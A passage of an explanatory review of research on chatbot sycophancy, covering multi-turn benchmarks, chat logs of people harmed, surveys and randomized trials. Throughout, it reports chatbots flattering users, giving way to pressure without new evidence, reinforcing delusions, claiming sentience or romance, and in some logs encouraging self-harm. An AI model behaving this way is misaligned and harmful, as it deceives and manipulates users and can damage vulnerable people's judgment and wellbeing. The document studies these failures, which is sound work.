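Part of the increase in agreement may come from models dropping their neutrality. Many assistants begin by saying that an AI has no opinions, but when users pressed for an answer without taking a side, models had taken a position in 96% of conversations by the fourth reply. Nogueira and colleagues ran each topic with a user on either side, so a model that stated a fixed opinion would match the user about half the time. That could account for an increase in agreement from 22% to roughly 50%. The further increase to 71% requires the model to lean towards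 the user's side.

The user's behavior also changes, because the researchers instructed the simulator to start with an open question, demand that the model pick a side in the third message and apply maximum pressure in the fifth. A model with a fixed amount of resistance would give way more often at the end because the last message is the hardest to resist. Some of the users' arguments may also have been good, and changing an answer because of a good argument isn't sycophancy.

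The effect of the pressure varied widely between models. In the full test of 13 models, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored an arguing user on 94.7% of topics, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 7.9%.

### Sycophancy and validation on separate scales

In all three tests so far, a model does well if it keeps its position. That is a poor standard for emotional conversations, where a model could resist every claim and still be unkind. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply says plainly that the earth is round and is warm about the humiliation. A model that gets the facts right but is cold or dismissive falls into what the researchers call the paternalism trap.

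Their test has 500 scenarios, of which 390 target sycophancy and 110 target what they call calibrated validation. Calibrated validation is close to emotional validation, in that the model acknowledges what the user has shared and describes it accurately, but it also includes leaving decisions to the user. Each scenario gives a simulated user a personality, a writing style and a plan for five messages. The model replies to each message, and the simulator follows the plan while adapting to what the model says.

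A judge then scores the whole conversation on both scales from 1 (pass) to 4 (a failure that is central to the reply or persists), and any score of 2 or more is a failure. The seven rules for sycophancy include resisting pressure, keeping praise and blame proportionate, and changing position when the user supplies good evidence. SYCON Bench has no equivalent of that last rule. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the model should change its mind, they recorded a flip in 25.

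They tested eight models with a baseline system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and with one that told the model to put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a third prompt, which kept most of the accuracy instructions but asked the model to show proportionate warmth and acknowledge what the user had disclosed. The table shows the percentage of conversations that failed under each prompt, labeled baseline, accuracy and balanced.

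| Model | Sycophancy: baseline | Accuracy | Balanced | Validation: baseline | Accuracy | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | – | 4.5 | 9.1 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | – | 0.9 | 25.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | – | 1.8 | 12.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
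| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | – | 26.4 | 40.0 | – |

At baseline, between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy conversations failed, and about a third of these failures scored 3 or 4. The most common fault, giving way to pressure without new evidence, occurred in 33% of the conversations on average. Conversations about family, friends and social life failed most often (57%) and those about science and technology least often (30%). The researchers suggest that technical subjects give a model facts it can check, while quarrels are mostly about feelings and loyalties. If so, Hanna's conversation about Ruth is among the kinds that models handle worst.

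The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, by 24 to 57 percentage points, and nearly all the remaining failures were mild. But failures of validation, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed, rose in all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. About half of the validation failures under this prompt scored 3 or 4.

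The balanced prompt mostly avoided that drawback. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models, while validation failures stayed below the baseline. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy further, so the two goals conflict somewhat. The results show that a model can be both warmer and less sycophantic on this test. However, the researchers adjusted the balanced prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, and a prompt written without knowledge of those rules might do worse.

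### Whether the model or the user escalates

For each failed conversation, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly, and Pulipaka and colleagues looked up which reply it came from. With the baseline prompt, 6% of the quoted sycophantic sentences were in the first reply, 17% in the second, 20% in the third, 26% in the fourth and 31% in the fifth, so 94% came after a single-turn test would have stopped. Failures also became more serious. Of those quoted from the first reply, 14% scored 3 or 4, compared with 28% to 31% of those quoted from the last three.

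If the clearest failure were equally likely to appear in any reply, about 20% of the quoted sentences would come from each one. A constant failure rate therefore doesn't fit these results, at least in its simplest form. The two other prompts changed how often models failed but hardly changed when they failed. Even with the accuracy prompt, 33% of the quoted sentences came from the last reply and 6% from the first.

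However, the 94% figure makes failures seem to start later than they do, because the judge quotes the clearest failure rather than the first. If a chatbot hints in its second reply that Ruth is selfish and says so outright in its fifth, the judge will probably quote the fifth. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how late failures begin.

The plan for the user's messages probably matters even more, because much of the steep increase in the overall figures comes from the user starting to push after the first reply. A model can't give way to pressure before the user has applied any, so only 2% of the sentences quoted for that fault came from the first reply. A different rule covers first judgments that already lean towards the user, which need no pressure. The sentences quoted for that rule were spread much more evenly over the five replies, at 17%, 18%, 16%, 21%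 and 28%. The remaining rise may only mean that models restated a biased judgment more strongly in later replies.

The selection of scenarios also affected the results. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in only one, kept that one. They also revised plans until the pressure was applied in full and the model had a real opportunity to fail. This makes the test demanding, so a 64.4% failure rate on it doesn't mean that 64.4% of ordinary conversations go wrong. Selection may also have made the rise steeper, since scenarios in which the last push succeeds were more likely to be kept.

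Selection probably doesn't explain most of the failures. In the 110 validation scenarios, where the researchers were looking for coldness rather than flattery, models still failed on sycophancy in 14.5% to 65.5% of conversations with the baseline prompt. Seven of the eight models failed less often than in the sycophancy scenarios, but usually not by much.

SPINE's results also suggest that the user has a large influence. By the fifth reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user but only 20% with SYCON Bench's fixed script. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of messages that used faulty logic. The simulator chose when to use each tactic, so emotional appeals may have come more often when the model was already wavering. Still, if distress makes a model more likely to yield, a user who grows more upset during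 a conversation could get increasing agreement even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

A stricter test would send a model the same message, such as Hanna's claim that work was just an excuse, either at the start of a conversation or after four neutral exchanges.

### The same question with and without a history

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design, using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, code, recipes and stress.

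The researchers then took ten disputes from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, choosing ones in which readers had ruled against the writer. They rewrote them as questions that any of the students might plausibly have asked, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered each question under three conditions: with no history, with each student's conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student based on those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

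| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Having more chances to agree can't explain the result, because the judge scores one reply to each question in every condition. A more insistent user can't explain it either, because the question is always the same and nobody pushes back. The history itself must have made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout more agreeable. But the effect was small in two of the other models and not significant in GPT 5.1, so it isn't a general property of language models.

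For three of the five models, a memory profile summarizing the user had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. If they are right, the increase is mostly due to a design decision that a developer could reverse. They also tried histories of the same length assembled from artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect in these two models doesn't depend on knowing the user.

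Llama 4 Scout's figures are less certain than the rest because it wrote nonsense when given some of the long histories, and the researchers had to leave out 38% of the real ones. The study also compares responses with and without a history, so it can't show whether agreement keeps growing between the first week and the second. The students' conversations were mostly about other things, such as statistics and dinner, which makes them very different from two weeks of messages about Ruth in which Hanna has already supplied a theory and the chatbot has agreed with part of it.

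### The chat app and the programming interface

Researchers usually run these tests through an API, which lets their software exchange messages with a model automatically. Ordinary users type into an app or a website, where the company may add its own instructions and safety filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the API with the chat website by holding 56 conversations, each 20 replies long, with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. For the website conversations, assistants copied in every message by hand.

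The conversations began with one of 14 openings, such as a conspiracy theory about vaccines or a user who had slept for two hours and felt that the elevators were responding to his thoughts. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

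ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behavior per reply through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface. Testing it only through the API would have greatly overstated the harmful behavior users encountered. The difference for ChatGPT-5 was much smaller and in the other direction, with 1.95 points through the API and 2.26 in the chat interface. No simple correction to API results would work, because even the direction of the difference depends on the model. The model behind an API can also change without notice. An earlier test of ChatGPT-5 through the same API, in August 2025, found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, but by October the proportions had reversed.

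The researchers told this simulated user, unlike the others, to be trusting and open to ideas, and to let itself be led into delusion without leading the way. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes to a similar degree for the first few replies. In the second half of the conversation, ChatGPT-4o did both much more than ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around its fourth reply and less often after that, whereas ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on.

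This is better evidence of escalation than a test with a stubborn user, because nobody had told the user to press harder. It still doesn't isolate the model's effect, since the user could pick up an idea from one reply and return it in a stronger form, which is the loop that *Technological folie à deux* describes. The difference between the two versions shows that the model strongly influences whether this loop develops.

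Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the graders often disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.68 for suggestions to seek help, so the findings about sycophancy are less reliable.

### Users who are upset rather than insistent

In most of these tests, the user wants the model to say a particular thing. A person who co-ruminates may not. Hanna might never ask the chatbot to agree that Ruth is selfish. She might just describe the cancelled trip again, add something she remembered in the night and say that she feels awful. SYCON Bench and SPINE would have nothing to score in that conversation, because it contains no claim for the chatbot to resist.

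FIGS comes closer, because its users reveal hurt, fear and self-doubt, and the judge checks whether the model responds to them. But a chatbot could pass on both scales and still keep Hanna dwelling on the problem. Suppose it says that the silence must be painful, points out that nobody knows Ruth's reasons, and asks Hanna to describe how she felt when the message arrived. That reply is accurate and kind, but if the chatbot sends similar replies every evening for two weeks, it will have encouraged much of what Rose's questionnaire measures. None of the tests measures how often a model reopens a subject the user was ready to leave.

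The tests also end too soon to cover what happens from one conversation to the next. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't cover relationships that span many sessions, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test the effect of memory. The study of 38 students used two weeks of history, but each question at the end was new. A closer test of the comparison with co-rumination would have a simulated user return to one problem over many sessions and ask the chatbot the same question each time, with and without its memory of earlier sessions.

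Simulated users also have no moods that change and no friends to call instead, and they keep writing until the test ends. A real user who felt better after two replies might close the app, and one who found the chatbot too agreeable might stop trusting it. The tests can show how a model would respond to someone who kept going, but not how many people keep going.

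## Chat logs and surveys of people who use chatbots

Researchers have collected logs of real conversations with chatbots and surveyed users about how they feel. These users choose when to open a chatbot, what to tell it and when to stop. The logs record what chatbots wrote but seldom how the user felt the next day. The surveys measure feelings, but usually only once, so it is hard to tell whether using chatbots makes people unhappy or whether unhappy people are more likely to use them.

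### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. Some uploaded their logs through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others shared them through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists also referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, that they could not parse or that showed no sign of delusions.

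About half of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some of the stories began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice, then began using the chatbot to think through their spiritual and romantic life, and eventually planned a wedding with one of the characters it played. Another person died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

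To describe the messages, the researchers wrote 28 labels, or codes, each with a definition and examples. Six codes cover sycophancy, four cover romantic or friendly attachment, eight cover delusional content and eight cover suicide, self-harm or violence. The last two record whether users mention feeling isolated or having a mental health diagnosis. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and scored how well it fitted a code from 0 to 10, and only high scores counted. The researchers also labeled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time.

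The table lists the six sycophancy codes. The last column shows how many of the messages the model flagged in this check also fitted the code according to most of the human raters.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
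| Summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Said that others admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None flagged |

Moore and colleagues write in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages contain some kind of sycophancy, but in their results they give the figure as more than 70%. Either figure may be too high. People confirmed only 4 of 13 "grand significance" labels. If that rate held throughout the logs, the real share of messages with this label would be about 12% rather than 37.5%, although 13 messages is a very small sample and the human raters often disagreed about this code. The labels for affirmation were more reliable, but the definition includes reassurance and validation of feelings, so a reply that only told Hanna her anger made sense would count.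 Summarizing what someone has said is also a normal part of listening well.

None of the codes covers going over the same problem again or dwelling on how bad it feels, so the study can't show how much of the talk resembled co-rumination.

### Which behaviors went with longer conversations

Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest ran to 5,067. To see which behaviors went with long conversations, Moore and colleagues fitted this equation for each code:

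log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message fits the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

If β₁ were 0.69, about twice as many messages would follow a message that fitted the code as one that didn't, at the same relative point in the conversation. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Giving the user's ideas grand significance was also among the seven strongest predictors.

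Flattery and declarations of love may well keep people writing, but the equation would give the same result if these messages were just more common in conversations that were long for other reasons. At the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 200-message conversation has 100. If romantic messages appear only in the longer one, they will predict more messages to come even if they have no effect. People who spend hours with a chatbot are probably more involved with it to begin with.

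The analysis also pools participants with very different habits. One person's median conversation was 6 messages and another's was 196, and a single participant supplied almost a third of all the messages. Comparing conversations only within each person would control for these lasting differences, but not for day-to-day changes in how involved someone was.

Of the 14 participants who shared more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. This is some evidence against a steady increase in conversation length, though the later conversations may date from after the participants' worst period.

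### What a sample chosen for harm can show

A sample like this can show what happened in serious cases, and that safeguards failed. Even a few such failures matter, whether or not they occur in other people's conversations. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%.

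The sample can't show how common such cases are, or which behaviors caused the harm. If a chatbot affirmed all its users in 65% of its messages, affirmation would be just as common in the logs of people who came to no harm. To find out how these 19 people's conversations differed, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues accept this, and warn against using their codes to decide whether a conversation is delusional. The logs also come mostly from one older model, GPT-4o, which accounted for about 81% of the chats.

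### How often Claude sides with people who ask for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Anthropic kept only those from unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 76% of these were about health, careers, relationships or personal finance.

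A second classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It classified 9% of the conversations as sycophantic. This is far below the failure rates Pulipaka and colleagues found, but their scenarios deliberately pressured the model and their judge applied different rules.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality, making up 12% of all conversations, so they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total (25% of 12% is 3% of all conversations). In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's side. In others, it helped users read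 romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Hanna's conversation about Ruth would belong to the first group.

Anthropic offers two reasons why relationship advice stood out. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the gap. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every subject, it would raise sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point (6% of conversations times a difference of 9 points). Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, which is probably more important. Pushback may also work better when the subject is a relationship, because Claude has no facts with which to defend its first answer.

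The link between pushback and sycophancy fits the controlled tests, in which models gave way under pressure, but it doesn't establish that models agree more as a conversation goes on. Each conversation received one verdict, with no record of which reply was sycophantic. Conversations with pushback probably also contain more replies, which give the model more chances to be sycophantic. Another Claude model graded the conversations, although Anthropic's staff checked a small number of verdicts by hand. The transcripts don't show what users did afterwards, or whom they would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude. Anthropic reports that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources.

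### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. 
Of these participants, 237 also donated a total of 464,687 messages.

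People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being on the whole (a coefficient of 0.27). But the 11.8% who said companionship was their main reason for using them had lower well-being (−0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Each estimate controls for the other and for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service. In the same model the coefficient for being single was −0.47, so the gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was about as large as the gap between single people and people with partners. Classifying people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot gave a smaller gap (−0.32), as did classifying them by the chats they donated (−0.27).

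Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. Among other users, well-being was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity, while among companionship users it barely varied with intensity (0.30 − 0.31, or −0.01). More disclosure was associated with slightly higher well-being among other users (0.08) but with lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30).

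The reversal may have occurred because people who disclosed a lot had more troubles to disclose. In the donated chats, emotional distress was a topic in 60.8% of high-disclosure conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. The reversal was also not significant when the researchers classified people by how they described the relationship. If disclosure itself did the harm, that would count against the idea that the damage comes from dwelling and endorsement.

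Loneliness may likewise precede chatbot use. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. In a model that controlled for the number of confidants instead of intensity, the companionship coefficient shrank to −0.22. The researchers acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and a single survey can't separate this from an effect of the chatbots. They also didn't measure sycophancy, so any harm from companionship use might be unrelated to chatbots agreeing with users.

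Many participants described benefits in their own words, including emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Some also described excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from other people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 13.1% of American youths had used generative AI for mental health advice, and 92.7% of those users found it helpful. These answers suggest that confiding in a chatbot doesn't make most people miserable, though a reply can feel helpful at the time and still do harm later.

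### Replika users before and after

Following the same people over time should help show which came first. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app. They looked for people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and compared each person's posts from the year before they first appeared on a Replika forum with those from the year after.

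The researchers compared Replika users with three other groups: people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants. They matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and how often their earlier posts expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or grief, which left 1,984 Replika users. Software trained on Reddit's mental health forums then estimated how many posts expressed each kind of distress.

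The table shows the estimated effect of Replika use relative to each comparison group, as a percentage. The figures in parentheses are in percentage points and come from a second method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users.

| Language in posts | Other chatbots | Voice assistants | No AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% (0.58) | +106% (0.58) | +63% (0.44) |
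| Suicidal thoughts | +52% (1.39) | +28% (0.95) | +38% (0.61) |
| Depression | +6% (1.28) | −5%, not significant (1.83) | +15% (1.67) |

By the second method, the difference in loneliness is only about one extra lonely post in every 200, despite the alarming percentages. Judging by the average changes, most of this gap seems to have arisen because lonely language became less common in the comparison groups, while it barely changed among Replika users. Replika may have kept people from recovering, or the people who chose it may have been those whose loneliness was likely to last.

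Matching can't rule out the second possibility, because it uses only what people wrote beforehand. Suppose a man's marriage ends in May, and he downloads Replika in June and writes lonelier posts all summer. He may have looked exactly like his matches in April, but the separation explains both the download and the lonelier posts. One of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner and had chosen a chatbot character who resembled her. People may also have started using the app well before their first forum post. And since the researchers collected users' entire Reddit histories, the later posts would include those on Replika forums, where people write about loneliness.

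Some findings were more favorable. Replika users wrote more about relationships with others than all three comparison groups, though some of those posts may have been about Replika itself. Expressions of anxiety were 20% less common among Replika users than among voice-assistant users by the first method, but there was no significant difference by the second. Interviewees valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, and several said it helped them reflect on their feelings.

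### Daily use and depression

The largest survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), covers AI use in general. It surveyed a non-random sample of people in all 50 states online. Of the 20,847 respondents, 10.3% used AI at least daily (HealthDay, 2026). Harvard Kennedy School reports that frequent users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression and reported more anxiety and irritability. The association with depressive symptoms was strongest in people aged 25 to 64 and in those who used AI mainly for personal purposes (HMP Global Learning Network, *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms*).

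If 20% of other people had moderate depression, 30% higher odds would mean that only about 24.5% of daily users had it. Daily use was more common among men, younger adults and people with more education. Men and better-educated people tend to report less depression, so gender and education can't easily explain the link, though the users' youth might contribute to it.

Depressed people might use AI slightly more because they sleep badly, see fewer friends or want advice about how they feel, and that alone could produce the whole association. If 10% of people without depression and 12.6% of people with depression used AI daily, daily users would have 30% higher odds of depression even if AI had no effect on anyone's mood. The influence could also run both ways, as it seemed to among the girls in the 2007 friendship study.

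Personal use is also a broad category. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it matters whether people were using AI to get emotional advice, look something up or improve their writing. Daily personal users would include both people who ask for recipes and people who ask whether a friend hates them.

### A patient who improved and then got worse

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a case that looks much like co-rumination with a chatbot. Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder, lay awake ruminating about colleagues who undermined her. She couldn't find a suitable therapist and began talking to a chatbot, which she found empathic and validating. Her doctor tracked her symptoms with two standard questionnaires, on which higher scores are worse.

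| | Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21) | Depression (PHQ-9, 0–27) |
|---|---|---|
| When she had begun using the chatbot | 16 | 14 |
| Six months later | 8 | 6 |
| Nine months later | 18 | 14 |

At six months, Ms A credited the chatbot with helping her reframe negative thoughts. By nine months, she had noticed that it mostly repeated her own language to her and sometimes amplified her rumination. She also felt more isolated from the peers she used to turn to. She agreed to take a higher dose of her antidepressant and started looking for a therapist in earnest.

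Nadkarni and colleagues don't say whether Ms A is a real patient, and their article doesn't state that she consented or that they changed details to protect her identity. The series it appeared in draws on discussions of hospital patients, but Ms A sees a primary care doctor. The case is best treated as an illustration of what doctors should look out for, not as evidence that it happens.

Even if she is real, her job could explain the relapse, since it had become more stressful between the two visits. It is also unclear whether the chatbot changed. The journal's publisher, Physicians Postgraduate Press, says in its summary of the case that the chatbot "increasingly mirrored rumination". The article says only that Ms A noticed the mirroring, which may have been there from the first week.

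Still, the case includes a measure of mood at several points, which the chat logs lack. If Hanna ended a conversation by thanking the chatbot, a researcher reading the log might assume that it had helped, even if she spent the next three hours going over Ruth's motives. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. For someone like Ms A, a short weekly questionnaire alongside the chat log would be more informative, because it could show whether the mirroring began before her symptoms rose or only after her work got worse.

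## Randomized experiments with users

Unlike surveys, randomized experiments can show how chatbots affect their users. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, so the groups should be alike on average at the start, and a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. In these experiments, sycophancy has affected how people judge a quarrel and how satisfied they are with the people around them. The experiments have not shown that it makes anyone depressed, though few researchers have checked.

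### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that either approved of the writer's behavior or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel of their own for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a critical one. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

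The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with sycophantic replies.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The differences were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of the participants who had received critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

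Participants trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Knowing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they were told a person had written it, but it swayed their judgment no more. A warm, human-like style made no difference to their judgment either.

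None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The 1.04-point difference could therefore mean that sycophancy made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both.

Ibrahim and colleagues have since compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so these results and the earlier ones can both be correct. But together they suggest that criticism accounted for some of the effect in the earlier experiments. If so, a chatbot might have to tell Hanna that her angry message to Ruth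 was harsh, because merely not siding with her might do little to make her reconsider it.

### The support people expect from friends

That study added to a series of five by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 3,075 participants in total. The series is the closest anyone has come to testing the comparison with co-rumination, because it measured how sycophancy affects people's relationships as well as their opinions.

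In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support from the person than from the AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They wanted practical advice about equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support (0.54) and for recognition of their strengths (0.73), but no higher for practical advice. The sycophantic chatbot thus provided more of what people said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

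In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing the same situation with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26).

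This second result doesn't fit the comparison with co-rumination well. Friends who co-ruminate keep returning to a problem, but people in this experiment felt closer to finished with it after a single agreeable conversation. The researchers asked about this feeling right after the chat, so it may not have lasted. Feeling finished could also do a different kind of harm from co-rumination, if Hanna no longer calls the friend who would have reminded her that Ruth sometimes does have to work.

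### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

For the main study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They chose from a list of 16 topics, most of which involved a possibly unwise choice, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked such topics because uncritical agreement about them could do real damage.

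All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic one to support the user's views and the challenging one to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without instructions, so for the neutral chatbot, the researchers had a second copy of the model remove any validating or affirming language from each reply.

Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap widened. They also found conversations with it more helpful, felt better afterward and were more inclined to act on its advice. That advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice.

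The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social contact, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the difference in how understood they felt by others was not statistically significant.

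Ibrahim and colleagues think that people were comparing the chatbot with their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't assign how understood people felt. For example, someone who had a disappointing month with friends might rate both their social life and their friends' understanding lower.

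Participants also became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale. This difference appeared early and stayed about the same, so the trial is better evidence for a lasting effect of sycophancy than for a growing one.

The effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, so they don't seem to be confined to isolated people. But none of these traits is a vulnerability to depression, and the children whom co-rumination seemed to harm in Lind and Gibb's study were those with that vulnerability.

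In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick their chatbot's style would therefore probably not reduce sycophancy much.

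### How the results fit the five predictions

The three-week trial bears on four of the five predictions from the comparison with co-rumination.

| Prediction | Result of the trial |
|---|---|
| Agreement rises over turns | No test, because the researchers fixed each chatbot's style |
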